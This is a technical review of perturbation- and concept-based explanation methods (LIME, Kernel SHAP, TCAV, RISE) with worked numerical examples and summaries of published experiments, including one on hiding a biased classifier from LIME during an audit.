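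ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

- x is the original input, and f is the network's output for the chosen class.
- z is an altered copy, and z′ is its description as a list of ones and zeros, one for each region (1 for on, 0 for off).
- g is a candidate model from the family G. Here G contains linear models, which give each region a weight and add up the weights of the regions that are on, usually with a constant called the intercept.
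- π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is the closeness weight. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
- Ω(g) is the complexity penalty. It is zero if g uses at most K regions and infinite if it uses more, so K is a hard limit on the length of the explanation.

Trying every set of K regions would take too long, so LIME picks the regions with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero. It then sets the weights of the chosen regions by least squares.

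The standard software for images differs slightly, according to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021). The software makes 1,000 copies of the image, switches each region off with probability one half in each copy, and uses a milder penalty that keeps all the regions. The user usually sees the five regions with the largest positive weights.

### A worked example with two regions

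Suppose a picture has two regions, and the network outputs 0.9 when both are on, 0.7 when only one is on, and 0.1 when neither is. The table compares these outputs with those of a linear model fitted to all four copies with equal weight.

| Region 1 | Region 2 | Network | Linear model | Network minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| On | Off | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Off | On | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
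| Off | Off | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The network's average output is 0.8 with region 1 on and 0.4 with it off, so region 1 gets a weight of 0.4. Region 2 gets the same weight by symmetry. Each region is on in half of the four inputs, so it contributes 0.2 on average. The average output is 0.6, so the intercept is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2.

The model misses every output by 0.1. An exact formula for the network needs an extra term:

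f = 0.1 + 0.6 z₁ + 0.6 z₂ − 0.4 z₁z₂.

The product z₁z₂ is an interaction. Switching a region on adds 0.6 if the other is off but only 0.2 if the other is on, because either region is nearly enough by itself. A linear model has to add the same amount in both cases, so its outputs for "both" and "neither" must have the same sum as its outputs for the two regions alone. The network's sums are 1.0 and 1.4. The equally weighted fit spreads the difference of 0.4 evenly over the four copies, which gives the error of 0.1 in each row. More copies would not reduce the error, since these four are the only possible ones.

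The closeness weights also affect the answer. If almost all the weight goes to copies with at most one region off, the fit matches 0.9 and 0.7 almost exactly. Each region then gets a weight of about 0.2, the intercept is about 0.5, and nearly all the error, about 0.4, is on the copy with neither region. So a region's importance can be 0.2 or 0.4 depending on σ, where 0.2 is the drop in output when only that region is removed and 0.4 is the average effect over all the copies.

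Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that a linear model may fit badly even near the input, and suggest telling the user how well it fits the altered copies. A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model reproduces. R² is 0.89 for the equally weighted fit above.

### The original experiments

To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues used classifiers for which they already knew which words mattered. These were logistic regressions and decision trees, trained to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs and restricted to using at most ten words from any one review. LIME's explanations, also limited to ten words, recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered. This is a fairly easy test, because both kinds of classifier are much simpler than a neural network and logistic regression is already close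 to linear.

Another experiment simulated a user who distrusts some of the evidence. The researchers marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy, and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated user then had to identify the untrustworthy predictions from the explanations alone. LIME's F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, ranged from 91.8 to 96.7 out of 100 across four classifiers and two sets of reviews. The best alternative, which approximates the whole classifier and uses the gradient of that approximation, scored between 81.7 and 94.3.

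The experiments with people began with a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism. It was right on 94.0% of test posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. LIME's explanations showed that it did worse on the web pages because it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Most workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked the better classifier after seeing explanations for a few posts. Other workers, with no training in machine learning, marked words for removal, and three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each produced a classifier that did much better on the web pages.

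In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

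These changes are large, but no comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations. LIME was also well suited to revealing this fault, because snow fills whole regions of a picture. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it would not work for a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because switching regions on and off cannot show that the tint is the reason.

### Kernel SHAP

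*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) keeps LIME's regression but changes how much each altered input counts, so that the regression produces Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. A region's Shapley value is the change in the output when that region is switched on, averaged over every order in which the regions could be switched on. In linear explanations of this kind, only Shapley values satisfy all three conditions that Lundberg and Lee consider desirable. One of these, local accuracy, requires the linear model's weights and intercept to add up exactly to the network's output for the original input.

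Their method, Kernel SHAP, drops the complexity penalty and gives a copy with s of its M regions on the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions from M. With ten regions, a copy with one or nine on counts 70 times as much as a copy with five on. The weight is infinite when all the regions or none are on, so the fit has to be exact for those two copies.

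In the two-region example, each region's Shapley value is the average of 0.6 and 0.2, which is again 0.4. The intercept is now 0.1, so the simple model predicts 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the original input, exactly the network's output. But it predicts 0.5 for either region alone, where the network outputs 0.7. Kernel SHAP removes the error at the original input, but its simple model still can't represent the interaction between the regions.

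Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit for a sickness score that was 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME. This is evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of a fair division, but Lundberg and Lee did not test whether the values help anyone predict what a classifier will do.

### Instability between runs

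LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same prediction by a classifier trained on breast cancer data, and only three features appeared consistently in the explanations.

Using more copies makes LIME's weights more consistent between runs. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weights settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the seventh power of the number of regions and, at the default σ, includes a factor of e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. LIME surely settles much sooner in practice, but the proof doesn't establish how many copies are enough. Extra copies also take time, and *BayLIME* (2020) notes that the best way to speed LIME up is to reduce the number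 of queries, which makes the inconsistency worse. Researchers have proposed choosing the copies systematically instead of at random (*Green LIME*), or running LIME several times and measuring the agreement (*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020)).

These remedies address random variation, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. The fit in the two-region example uses every possible copy, so it would be the same on every run, yet it matches none of the outputs. The explanation also depends on the fill-in colour. *GLIME* (2023) compared lists of the most important regions under different fill-ins, dividing the number of regions that two lists share by the number that appear in either. The result stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 copies, which means that two lists of five regions would differ by at least one region.

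One cause is that a region may already have nearly the same colour as the fill-in. Switching it off then barely changes the picture, so LIME gives it a weight near zero, even if the network depends on it. This follows from the formulas of Garreau and Mardaoui.

### Dependence on the choice of regions

LIME can also understate a shape's importance when region boundaries cut through it. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one region, LIME gives that region a weight of 1. If the shape crosses p regions and LIME weights the copies almost equally, each region gets roughly 1/2^(p−1), which is a half for two regions and a sixteenth for five. This holds even if one region contains only a sliver of the shape. The output depends on all the parts being lit at once, which is another interaction that a linear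 model can't express.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, 2026) measured the effect on a network that sorts scanned documents. They compared two common superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with a plain grid and with boxes drawn around the text. In the table, agreement is the rank correlation between repeated runs. Insertion restores regions to a blank page in order of importance, and deletion removes them in the same order. Both track the network's score, which should be high for insertion and low for deletion.

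| Regions | Agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Grid of 4 by 4 | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, with the background as one more region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results to regions that follow the page layout. The insertion and deletion scores for text boxes fit this explanation, but the plain grid, which ignores where the text is, had the highest agreement. Much of the gain in agreement probably comes from having fewer regions, because LIME then has fewer weights to estimate from the same number of copies. Even the best-fitting linear model left more than 40% of the variation unexplained, and it had the worst deletion score, so a relatively good fit does not guarantee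 that LIME ranks the regions well.

The choice of regions also affected whether LIME found a known fault. Many of the documents carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier studies had found that networks use these codes as a shortcut. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Someone checking the network with SLIC could easily have missed the shortcut. The comparison is somewhat one-sided because it leaves out documents where SLIC ranked the code highly and text boxes did not.

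The usual reply is that users should choose regions to suit their data. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), a study that included pictures of tobacco plants, gives the same advice and found Quickshift, LIME's default, less suitable than the alternatives. This helps when the user has a good idea of what the network might be using, but text boxes, for example, would not reveal that a network relied on blank margins.

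### Hiding a biased classifier from LIME

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how someone could hide a bias from a regulator who uses LIME. The owner combines a biased classifier f with a harmless one ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Slack and colleagues used a detector to choose between a biased classifier and a harmless one. They built the detector by altering real records the way LIME does and training an ordinary classifier to tell the altered records from the originals. Real people get the biased classifier's decision, but most of LIME's altered copies don't look like real data, so LIME fits its linear model to the harmless classifier.

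They tested the attack on three sets of records. In COMPAS, which covers 6,172 defendants in Florida, the biased classifier labelled defendants high-risk if they were African American and low-risk otherwise. The harmless classifier used an invented feature with no connection to race. The combined classifier made the same decision as the biased one for every defendant in the test set, but LIME ranked the invented feature first for all of them. For one defendant, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0, and the weight on the invented feature was 0.42. The attack also worked on all the test records in a set on crime in American communities, and on 91% of those in a set on German loan applicants, where the bias concerned gender.

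Kernel SHAP was harder to fool. With one invented feature, the attack moved importance away from race for 84% of the COMPAS defendants, but with two features it removed race from first place for only 67%. Slack and colleagues attribute this resistance to local accuracy, which tends to spread importance over several features. The combined classifier also agreed with the biased one on only 91% of the defendants, so this version of the attack preserved only part of the bias.

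*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) proposes a defence that detects the attack and corrects the explanation. The defence worked on several datasets, though better for SHAP than for LIME because SHAP's altered inputs are more realistic. But the regulator needs realistic records, which can be expensive or difficult to collect, and has to pay for the extra queries. A regulator who could inspect the whole system rather than only its outputs might find the component that recognises altered inputs.

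The attack exploits LIME's altered inputs, not its linear model, so it is a problem with LIME as an interventionist method. A network not built to deceive has no such detector, but it may also behave differently on off-distribution inputs. Methods that leave the input alone avoid this attack, but they can still be manipulated in other ways. Slack and colleagues cite work in which other researchers changed heat maps almost at will by altering a picture in ways people could not see.

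### The cost of queries, and large language models

A LIME explanation takes roughly as much computation as running the network once for each altered copy. In 2016, explaining one prediction by Inception took about ten minutes. If gradients are available, users can get a similar result with less computation. Garreau and Mardaoui summed Integrated Gradients over LIME's regions, which took 20 runs of the network instead of 1,000. This method still requires altered pictures, faded step by step towards the fill-in, but no linear model. For a very small network, the two methods chose almost exactly the same top five regions. For a later version of Inception, the overlap was 0.35, measured as in *GLIME*, compared with about 0.05 by chance.

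Queries to large language models cost much more, and many users can't access the gradients. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) estimates Shapley values for language models that classify financial records, using random orderings of the features instead of a regression. Explaining one record with 21 features took about 440 calls to the model. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used Kernel SHAP to estimate how much each of 100 adjectives influences five language models, which took about 1,425,000 calls.

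The main experiment used 200 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of adjectives for each question. This was enough to identify the adjectives with large effects, but the estimates for those in the middle were noisier. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) used between 1,000 and 7,000 copies to explain text classifiers based on much smaller language models, such as BERT, and found that the number of copies greatly affected LIME's performance.

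Another way to save money is to query a cheaper model. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) runs LIME and Kernel SHAP on a small language model and uses the results to explain an expensive one, after checking whether the small model is a suitable substitute. This saved up to 88% of the cost for GPT-4o, the most expensive model in the study. But the linear model then approximates the small model rather than the expensive one, so the explanation is useful only if both respond to altered inputs in much the same way.

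## TCAV: explanation with example images of a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how a concept that a person chooses, such as stripes, influences a network's output for a class, such as zebra. If the user supplied sepia photographs, TCAV could test whether a classifier relies on a sepia tint, which LIME cannot do. TCAV is explicit because the example pictures come from outside both the network and the input.

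### How TCAV works

1. Collect pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations of one layer. If the layer has m units, each picture becomes a point in a space with m dimensions.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the concept's side, with length 1.
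4. For each picture of the class, compute how fast the class's logit changes as the activations move in the direction v.
5. Report the share of those pictures for which the logit rises.

Let a(x) be the layer's activations for picture x, and let h_k be the function that the remaining layers compute from those activations to the logit of class k. The derivative along v is

D(x) = lim (ε→0) [h_k(a(x) + εv) − h_k(a(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(a(x)) · v,

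and the TCAV score is the number of pictures in class k with D(x) > 0, divided by the number of pictures in the class. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes the network towards the class, and a score near 0 means that it pushes the network away. The calculation uses a gradient, so on this point the 2022 table by AlRegib and Prabhushankar is right and *VOICE* is wrong.

Suppose a layer has only two units. Two striped pictures have the activations (5, 12) and (11, 4), and two random pictures have (1, 9) and (7, 1). The sum 4a₁ + 3a₂ is 56 for both striped pictures and 31 for both random ones, so the line 4a₁ + 3a₂ = 43.5 separates the groups with equal margins. The direction perpendicular to this line is (4, 3), and dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The table shows the results of applying v to four pictures of zebras.

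| Zebra picture | Gradient of the zebra logit | Derivative along v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 0.4 |
| 4 | (−2, 1) | −1.0 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.75. Picture 2 counts as much as picture 1, although its derivative is 11 times smaller. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on adversarial attacks against concept-based explanations, defines an alternative score that averages the derivatives. That score would be 0.45 here.

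Counting only signs is a particular problem in late layers. In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as GoogLeNet, the gradient of a logit at the last convolutional layer is the same for every picture, as the comparison of CAM and Grad-CAM showed. The derivative along v is therefore also the same for every picture. Unless it is zero, each run gives a score of 0 or 1, however weak the concept's influence.

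### The significance test

Any two sets of pictures give a direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if a two-sided t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, and they halve the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores with those of directions trained on random pictures alone.

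The test can remove spurious results. In one layer of GoogLeNet, dots had a high score for zebras, but the result did not pass. However, a result can pass even if the effect is small. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is about 4.5 standard errors above 0.5. The test also cannot detect badly chosen concept pictures, because they stay the same in every run.

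### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were unsurprising. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results suggested biases, such as linking aprons with women and ping-pong balls with a particular race. The link with race grew stronger in layers closer to the output, though some of this increase may come from late layers pushing scores towards 0 or 1. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested.

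These findings are plausible, but nobody knew independently what the two networks relied on, so the researchers set up a test in which they could find out. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, the caption always named the right class, while with 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

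They tested each network on pictures without captions to see whether it had learned to use the picture or the caption. Accuracy should stay high if the network relies on the picture and fall if it relies on the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for the picture and the caption as separate concepts. The examples for the caption concept kept the written word but shuffled all the other pixels.

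For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture at every noise level, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise, and so did the picture's score. This agreement is the paper's best evidence that TCAV is faithful, because accuracy was measured without TCAV. But the test covered only four networks and two concepts that are unusually easy to tell apart. Pictures without captions are also off-distribution for networks trained on captioned ones.

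Kim and colleagues then asked 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer the same question using heat maps. They used the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise and two heat map methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker completed six tasks on one network. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their heat maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption from 1 to 10. Workers correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

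The study is good evidence that these heat maps were hard to interpret. It does not show that people would do better with TCAV, because none of the workers saw TCAV scores. A score for "caption" needs less interpretation than a heat map, but anyone who sees it also learns that the caption is a possible explanation.

The medical experiment used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for an unrelated sign. For grade 1, the score was relatively high for a type of aneurysm that is more common at grade 2. The network often graded mild cases as 2 instead of 1, so TCAV may have found the reason for this mistake. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these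 aneurysms less weight at grade 1. Nobody tested whether this would correct the grades.

### What the examples add

The doctor could ask about aneurysms in her own terms and get an answer about a whole grade of the disease. With heat maps, she would have had to inspect many retinas one at a time and decide what the marked regions had in common. A heat map that marks a zebra's flank also doesn't show whether its stripes, colour or shape mattered to the network.

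Users can make finer comparisons by replacing the random pictures, as Kim and colleagues do when they test stripes by training the classifier to separate striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones. The classifier's accuracy also gives a rough idea of where in the network a concept becomes available. Colours were easy to separate in every layer of the networks they tested, while objects and people were easier to separate in later layers.

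The drawback is that TCAV can test only concepts that users think of. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, many students thought of snow only after seeing LIME's explanations. With TCAV, somebody would have had to suspect snow already and collect pictures of it.

### When a direction mixes several concepts

A direction represents whatever distinguishes the example pictures from the others, which may include more than the user's label describes. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction trained on pictures of CEOs, the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs wore suits.

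Nicolson and colleagues studied this mixing with Elements, a collection of artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes. In the ordinary version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers. In another version, only triangles could be red. Red then also had a high score, although colour was not part of the class definition.

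Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably did not use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. They think the direction for red was partly a direction for triangles. But perfect accuracy on those pictures shows only that the network could recognize triangles without red. Red was a reliable sign of a triangle in this version, so the network may have treated it as weak evidence, and TCAV counts a tiny positive influence as much as a large one. Either way, a user who read the score as a measure of importance would overestimate the role of red.

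In a third version, red and triangles always appeared together. The directions for the two concepts became almost as similar to each other as repeated estimates of a single concept's direction. Separating the concepts would have required example pictures from elsewhere, such as red squares.

### How the counterexamples change the meaning

The pictures without the concept also affect the result. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled and three that should not matter: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the photograph. They computed each direction from 70 example pictures.

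The linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the counterexamples were random photographs. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the counterexamples were photographs in which experts had marked the feature as absent, but this also changed what the directions represented. The direction for "regular vascular structures" became most similar to the one for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two concepts now had the same counterexamples. If so, both directions partly represented "has visible vascular structures".

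The TCAV scores did not reveal these problems. With either set of counterexamples, irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of clinical scores was meaningful. They found the fault by comparing the directions of related concepts, and they recommend doing this before interpreting any scores.

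### Disagreement between layers and between runs

The user also has to choose a layer. Nicolson and colleagues proved that directions in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers has the unusual form of a linear function plus a function that repeats with each step along the direction. A concept's score can therefore differ between layers even if the concept is easy to detect in all of them.

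They measured agreement between layers as |2q − 1|, where q is the share of layers in which the concept scored higher than random directions, so 1 means that all layers agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But 23% of the results for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Testing several layers reveals such conflicts but does not resolve them. In the melanoma network, for example, the ruler seemed to count towards cancer in one layer and against it in another.

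Scores also vary between runs because the random pictures differ. In the worked example, another random sample might give the direction (0.6, 0.8). The derivative for picture 2 would then change from 0.2 to −0.2, and the score would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on image, tabular, text and combined image-text data agreed with this.

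However, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant in most of their settings. They attribute this largely to pictures whose derivatives are close to zero. No matter how precise the direction becomes, the small remaining error can still change the sign of these derivatives. All the derivatives use the same direction, so many can change sign together.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance falls in proportion to the number of runs. Averaging the derivatives instead of counting their signs should also help, because they proved that the variance of each derivative falls as 1/N. Neither remedy corrects a poor choice of concept pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different sets of pictures of the same concept gave quite different directions.

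### Why TCAV is non-interventionist

TCAV measures how the logit would change if the activations moved towards a concept, but it doesn't need to move the activations or change any pixels. The derivative equals the gradient multiplied by v, and backpropagation gives the gradient for the original picture. TCAV is therefore non-interventionist, although Kim and colleagues call it "a type of global perturbation method".

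TCAV would still be non-interventionist in AlRegib and Prabhushankar's sense if a program added a small multiple of v to the activations and reran the later layers, because the input would stay the same. The intervention would be inside the network, as in activation patching. TCAV runs the network on extra pictures, but these are usually ordinary photographs, not altered copies of the input. The method doesn't require shuffled pictures, which the caption experiment used because they suited that test.

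TCAV leaves the input alone, so it avoids grey patches and other unnatural changes. But a derivative measures only the effect of a very small change. If a network's response to stripes has levelled off, the derivative for a zebra image can be zero even though the network would not recognise the animal without its stripes. Removing the stripes and running the network again could reveal this dependence.

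### Language models and automatic discovery

TCAV needs activations and gradients but not images, so it also works on language models. Wenkmann and Garreau tested it on a model that classifies film reviews and on SmolLM2, a small general-purpose language model, using sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts. The directions became more stable with more random examples, as they did for images.

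Researchers also use concept directions to steer language models, by adding a direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model generates text. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work that steers traits such as honesty in this way. Steering can help check what a direction represents. If adding the direction for honesty does not make the text more honest, the direction probably represents something else. Success is harder to interpret, because the direction may combine honesty with another trait. For example, if the honest examples are also more cautious than the others, steering may increase both honesty and caution. Successful steering also does not show that the model relied on this direction when it produced its original answer.

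Some methods find concepts without people supplying examples. Wenkmann and Garreau mention ACE (2019), which cuts pictures of a class into segments and groups those with similar activations. Each group serves as the examples for one concept. This saves labelling and could reveal a concept that nobody thought to test, such as the snow behind the wolves. But a person still has to look at each group and decide what it shows, and a group that seems to show snow may just as well show brightness. A doctor asking about aneurysms also still needs pictures of aneurysms, unless one of the groups happens to show them.

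ACE discovers concepts automatically, taking its examples from the class's own pictures, so it needs less outside information than TCAV and is less clearly explicit. But it has to run the network on segments cut out of those pictures, which makes it interventionist.

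## RISE: masking the input many times

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) runs a network on thousands of copies of a picture, each with different parts hidden. It then makes a heat map that gives the highest values to the parts that tend to be visible when the network's score for a class is high. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) designed the method for networks whose parameters the user cannot see. RISE is interventionist because it needs altered pictures to make the heat map. It is non-explicit because it needs no surrogate model, no example pictures and no change to the network. It therefore shows the drawbacks that come only from altering the input.

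In one example from the RISE paper, a ResNet-50 recognised both sheep and a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The heat map for "cow" marked the black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network saw few black sheep in training.

### Covering one patch at a time

The simplest interventionist method hides one part of the picture at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian and a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the network then predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

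In a picture of a car, the feature map with the strongest activation highlighted the text on the car, but the prediction depended most on a wheel. A strong activation can therefore influence the prediction less than a weaker one. Altering the input is a direct way to check which parts of the image have more influence.

The result depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and preferred 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. A single square can also miss duplicated evidence. If either the dog's face or its body is enough for the prediction, hiding only one changes little, and both look unimportant on the map. RISE reduces this problem by hiding parts in random combinations.

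### How RISE works

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and make each cell visible (1) or hidden (0) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, with gradual transitions between cells, and cut out a mask of 224 by 224 pixels, the size of the picture, at a random position.
3. Multiply the picture by the mask, which dims the hidden parts.
4. Run the network on the masked picture and record the probability of the class.
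5. Repeat with thousands of masks and average the masks, weighting each by the probability it produced.

The value for pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) M_i(λ),

where N is the number of masks, M_i is the i-th mask, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average value of a mask, here about 0.5. If the masks contained only ones and zeros, S(λ) would estimate the network's average output over all the masks that leave pixel λ visible.

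The coarse grid limits the number of possible masks to 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, before the random shift. Hiding each pixel independently would allow 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶. Independent hiding could also change the output for reasons unrelated to the objects in the picture, because networks can react strongly to slight changes in pixel values.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per picture for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Each mask requires one run of the network, called a forward pass. For LIME, they used 1,000 copies per picture. Their sliding square is 64 pixels wide and moves 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 passes if it stays inside the picture. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Explaining ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with 8,000 masks each would take 400 million forward passes.

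Users can run many masked copies at once, and the same masks work for every class because the network scores all classes in each pass. But the random error falls only with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs heavy computation and that its maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects vary in size. They suggest choosing fewer masks more intelligently but leave this to future work.

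Prabhushankar and AlRegib call it impractical to try every combination of features. RISE doesn't need to, because a random sample is enough to estimate an average. The sample may still miss a rare combination that has a large effect.

RISE needs only one number from the network for each masked copy, so it also works on networks that do other tasks. Petsiuk and colleagues used it to explain single words in a caption, such as "horse" and "carriage", by recording the probability the network gave each word.

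### The same information as LIME

In the two-region example from LIME, the network outputs 0.9 with both regions visible, 0.7 with only one and 0.1 with neither. Suppose RISE draws the four possible masks equally often. Region 1 is visible in two of them, with outputs of 0.9 and 0.7, so its score is (0.9 + 0.7) / (4 × 0.5) = 0.8, the average output when it is visible. When region 1 is hidden, the average output is (0.7 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.4. The difference between the two averages is 0.4, the same as the coefficient LIME found with equal weights.

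The RISE score is only the first average, 0.8, which *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes as the mean prediction when a pixel is included. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares RISE to the Banzhaf value, which averages the effect of adding a region, as the Shapley value does, but gives equal weight to every combination of the other regions. Unlike the Banzhaf value, RISE does not subtract the mean prediction when the region is excluded.

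This omission does not change the ranking of the regions. If each region is visible half the time, independently of the others, then

RISE score = average output over all masks + ½ × LIME's coefficient,

which is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 in the example. The first term is the same for every region. It does affect how to read the map, because a region with no influence at all would score 0.6 here. Only the differences within a map are informative.

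RISE and LIME therefore get the same information from the same queries, although RISE is non-explicit and LIME is explicit. In practice their maps differ because LIME usually hides superpixels and gives more weight to copies close to the original. LIME's explicit model has the advantage that the user can check how well it fits. A network with outputs of 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 would have no interaction between the regions, yet it would get the same RISE scores as the network in the example. LIME's R² would distinguish the two, since it would be 1 for this network and 0.89 for the one in the example.

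### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced two tests for heat maps, deletion and insertion, as alternatives to localisation tests. Localisation tests penalise a map for marking the road in a picture of a car, even if the network relies on the road.

In the deletion test, a program sets pixels to a constant value, starting with the most important according to the heat map. It records the class probability after each step and plots it against the fraction of pixels removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve. A low score is better, since removing the pixels that matter should make the probability fall early. In the two-region example, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.1, so the area is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The insertion test starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is better.

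RISE had the best scores on ImageNet for both networks and both tests:

| Method | ResNet-50, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | VGG-16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

Most of these differences are clear, but RISE beats LIME on deletion with VGG-16 by only 0.0034 before rounding, and RISE's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.0025. RISE also used four to eight times as many queries as LIME.

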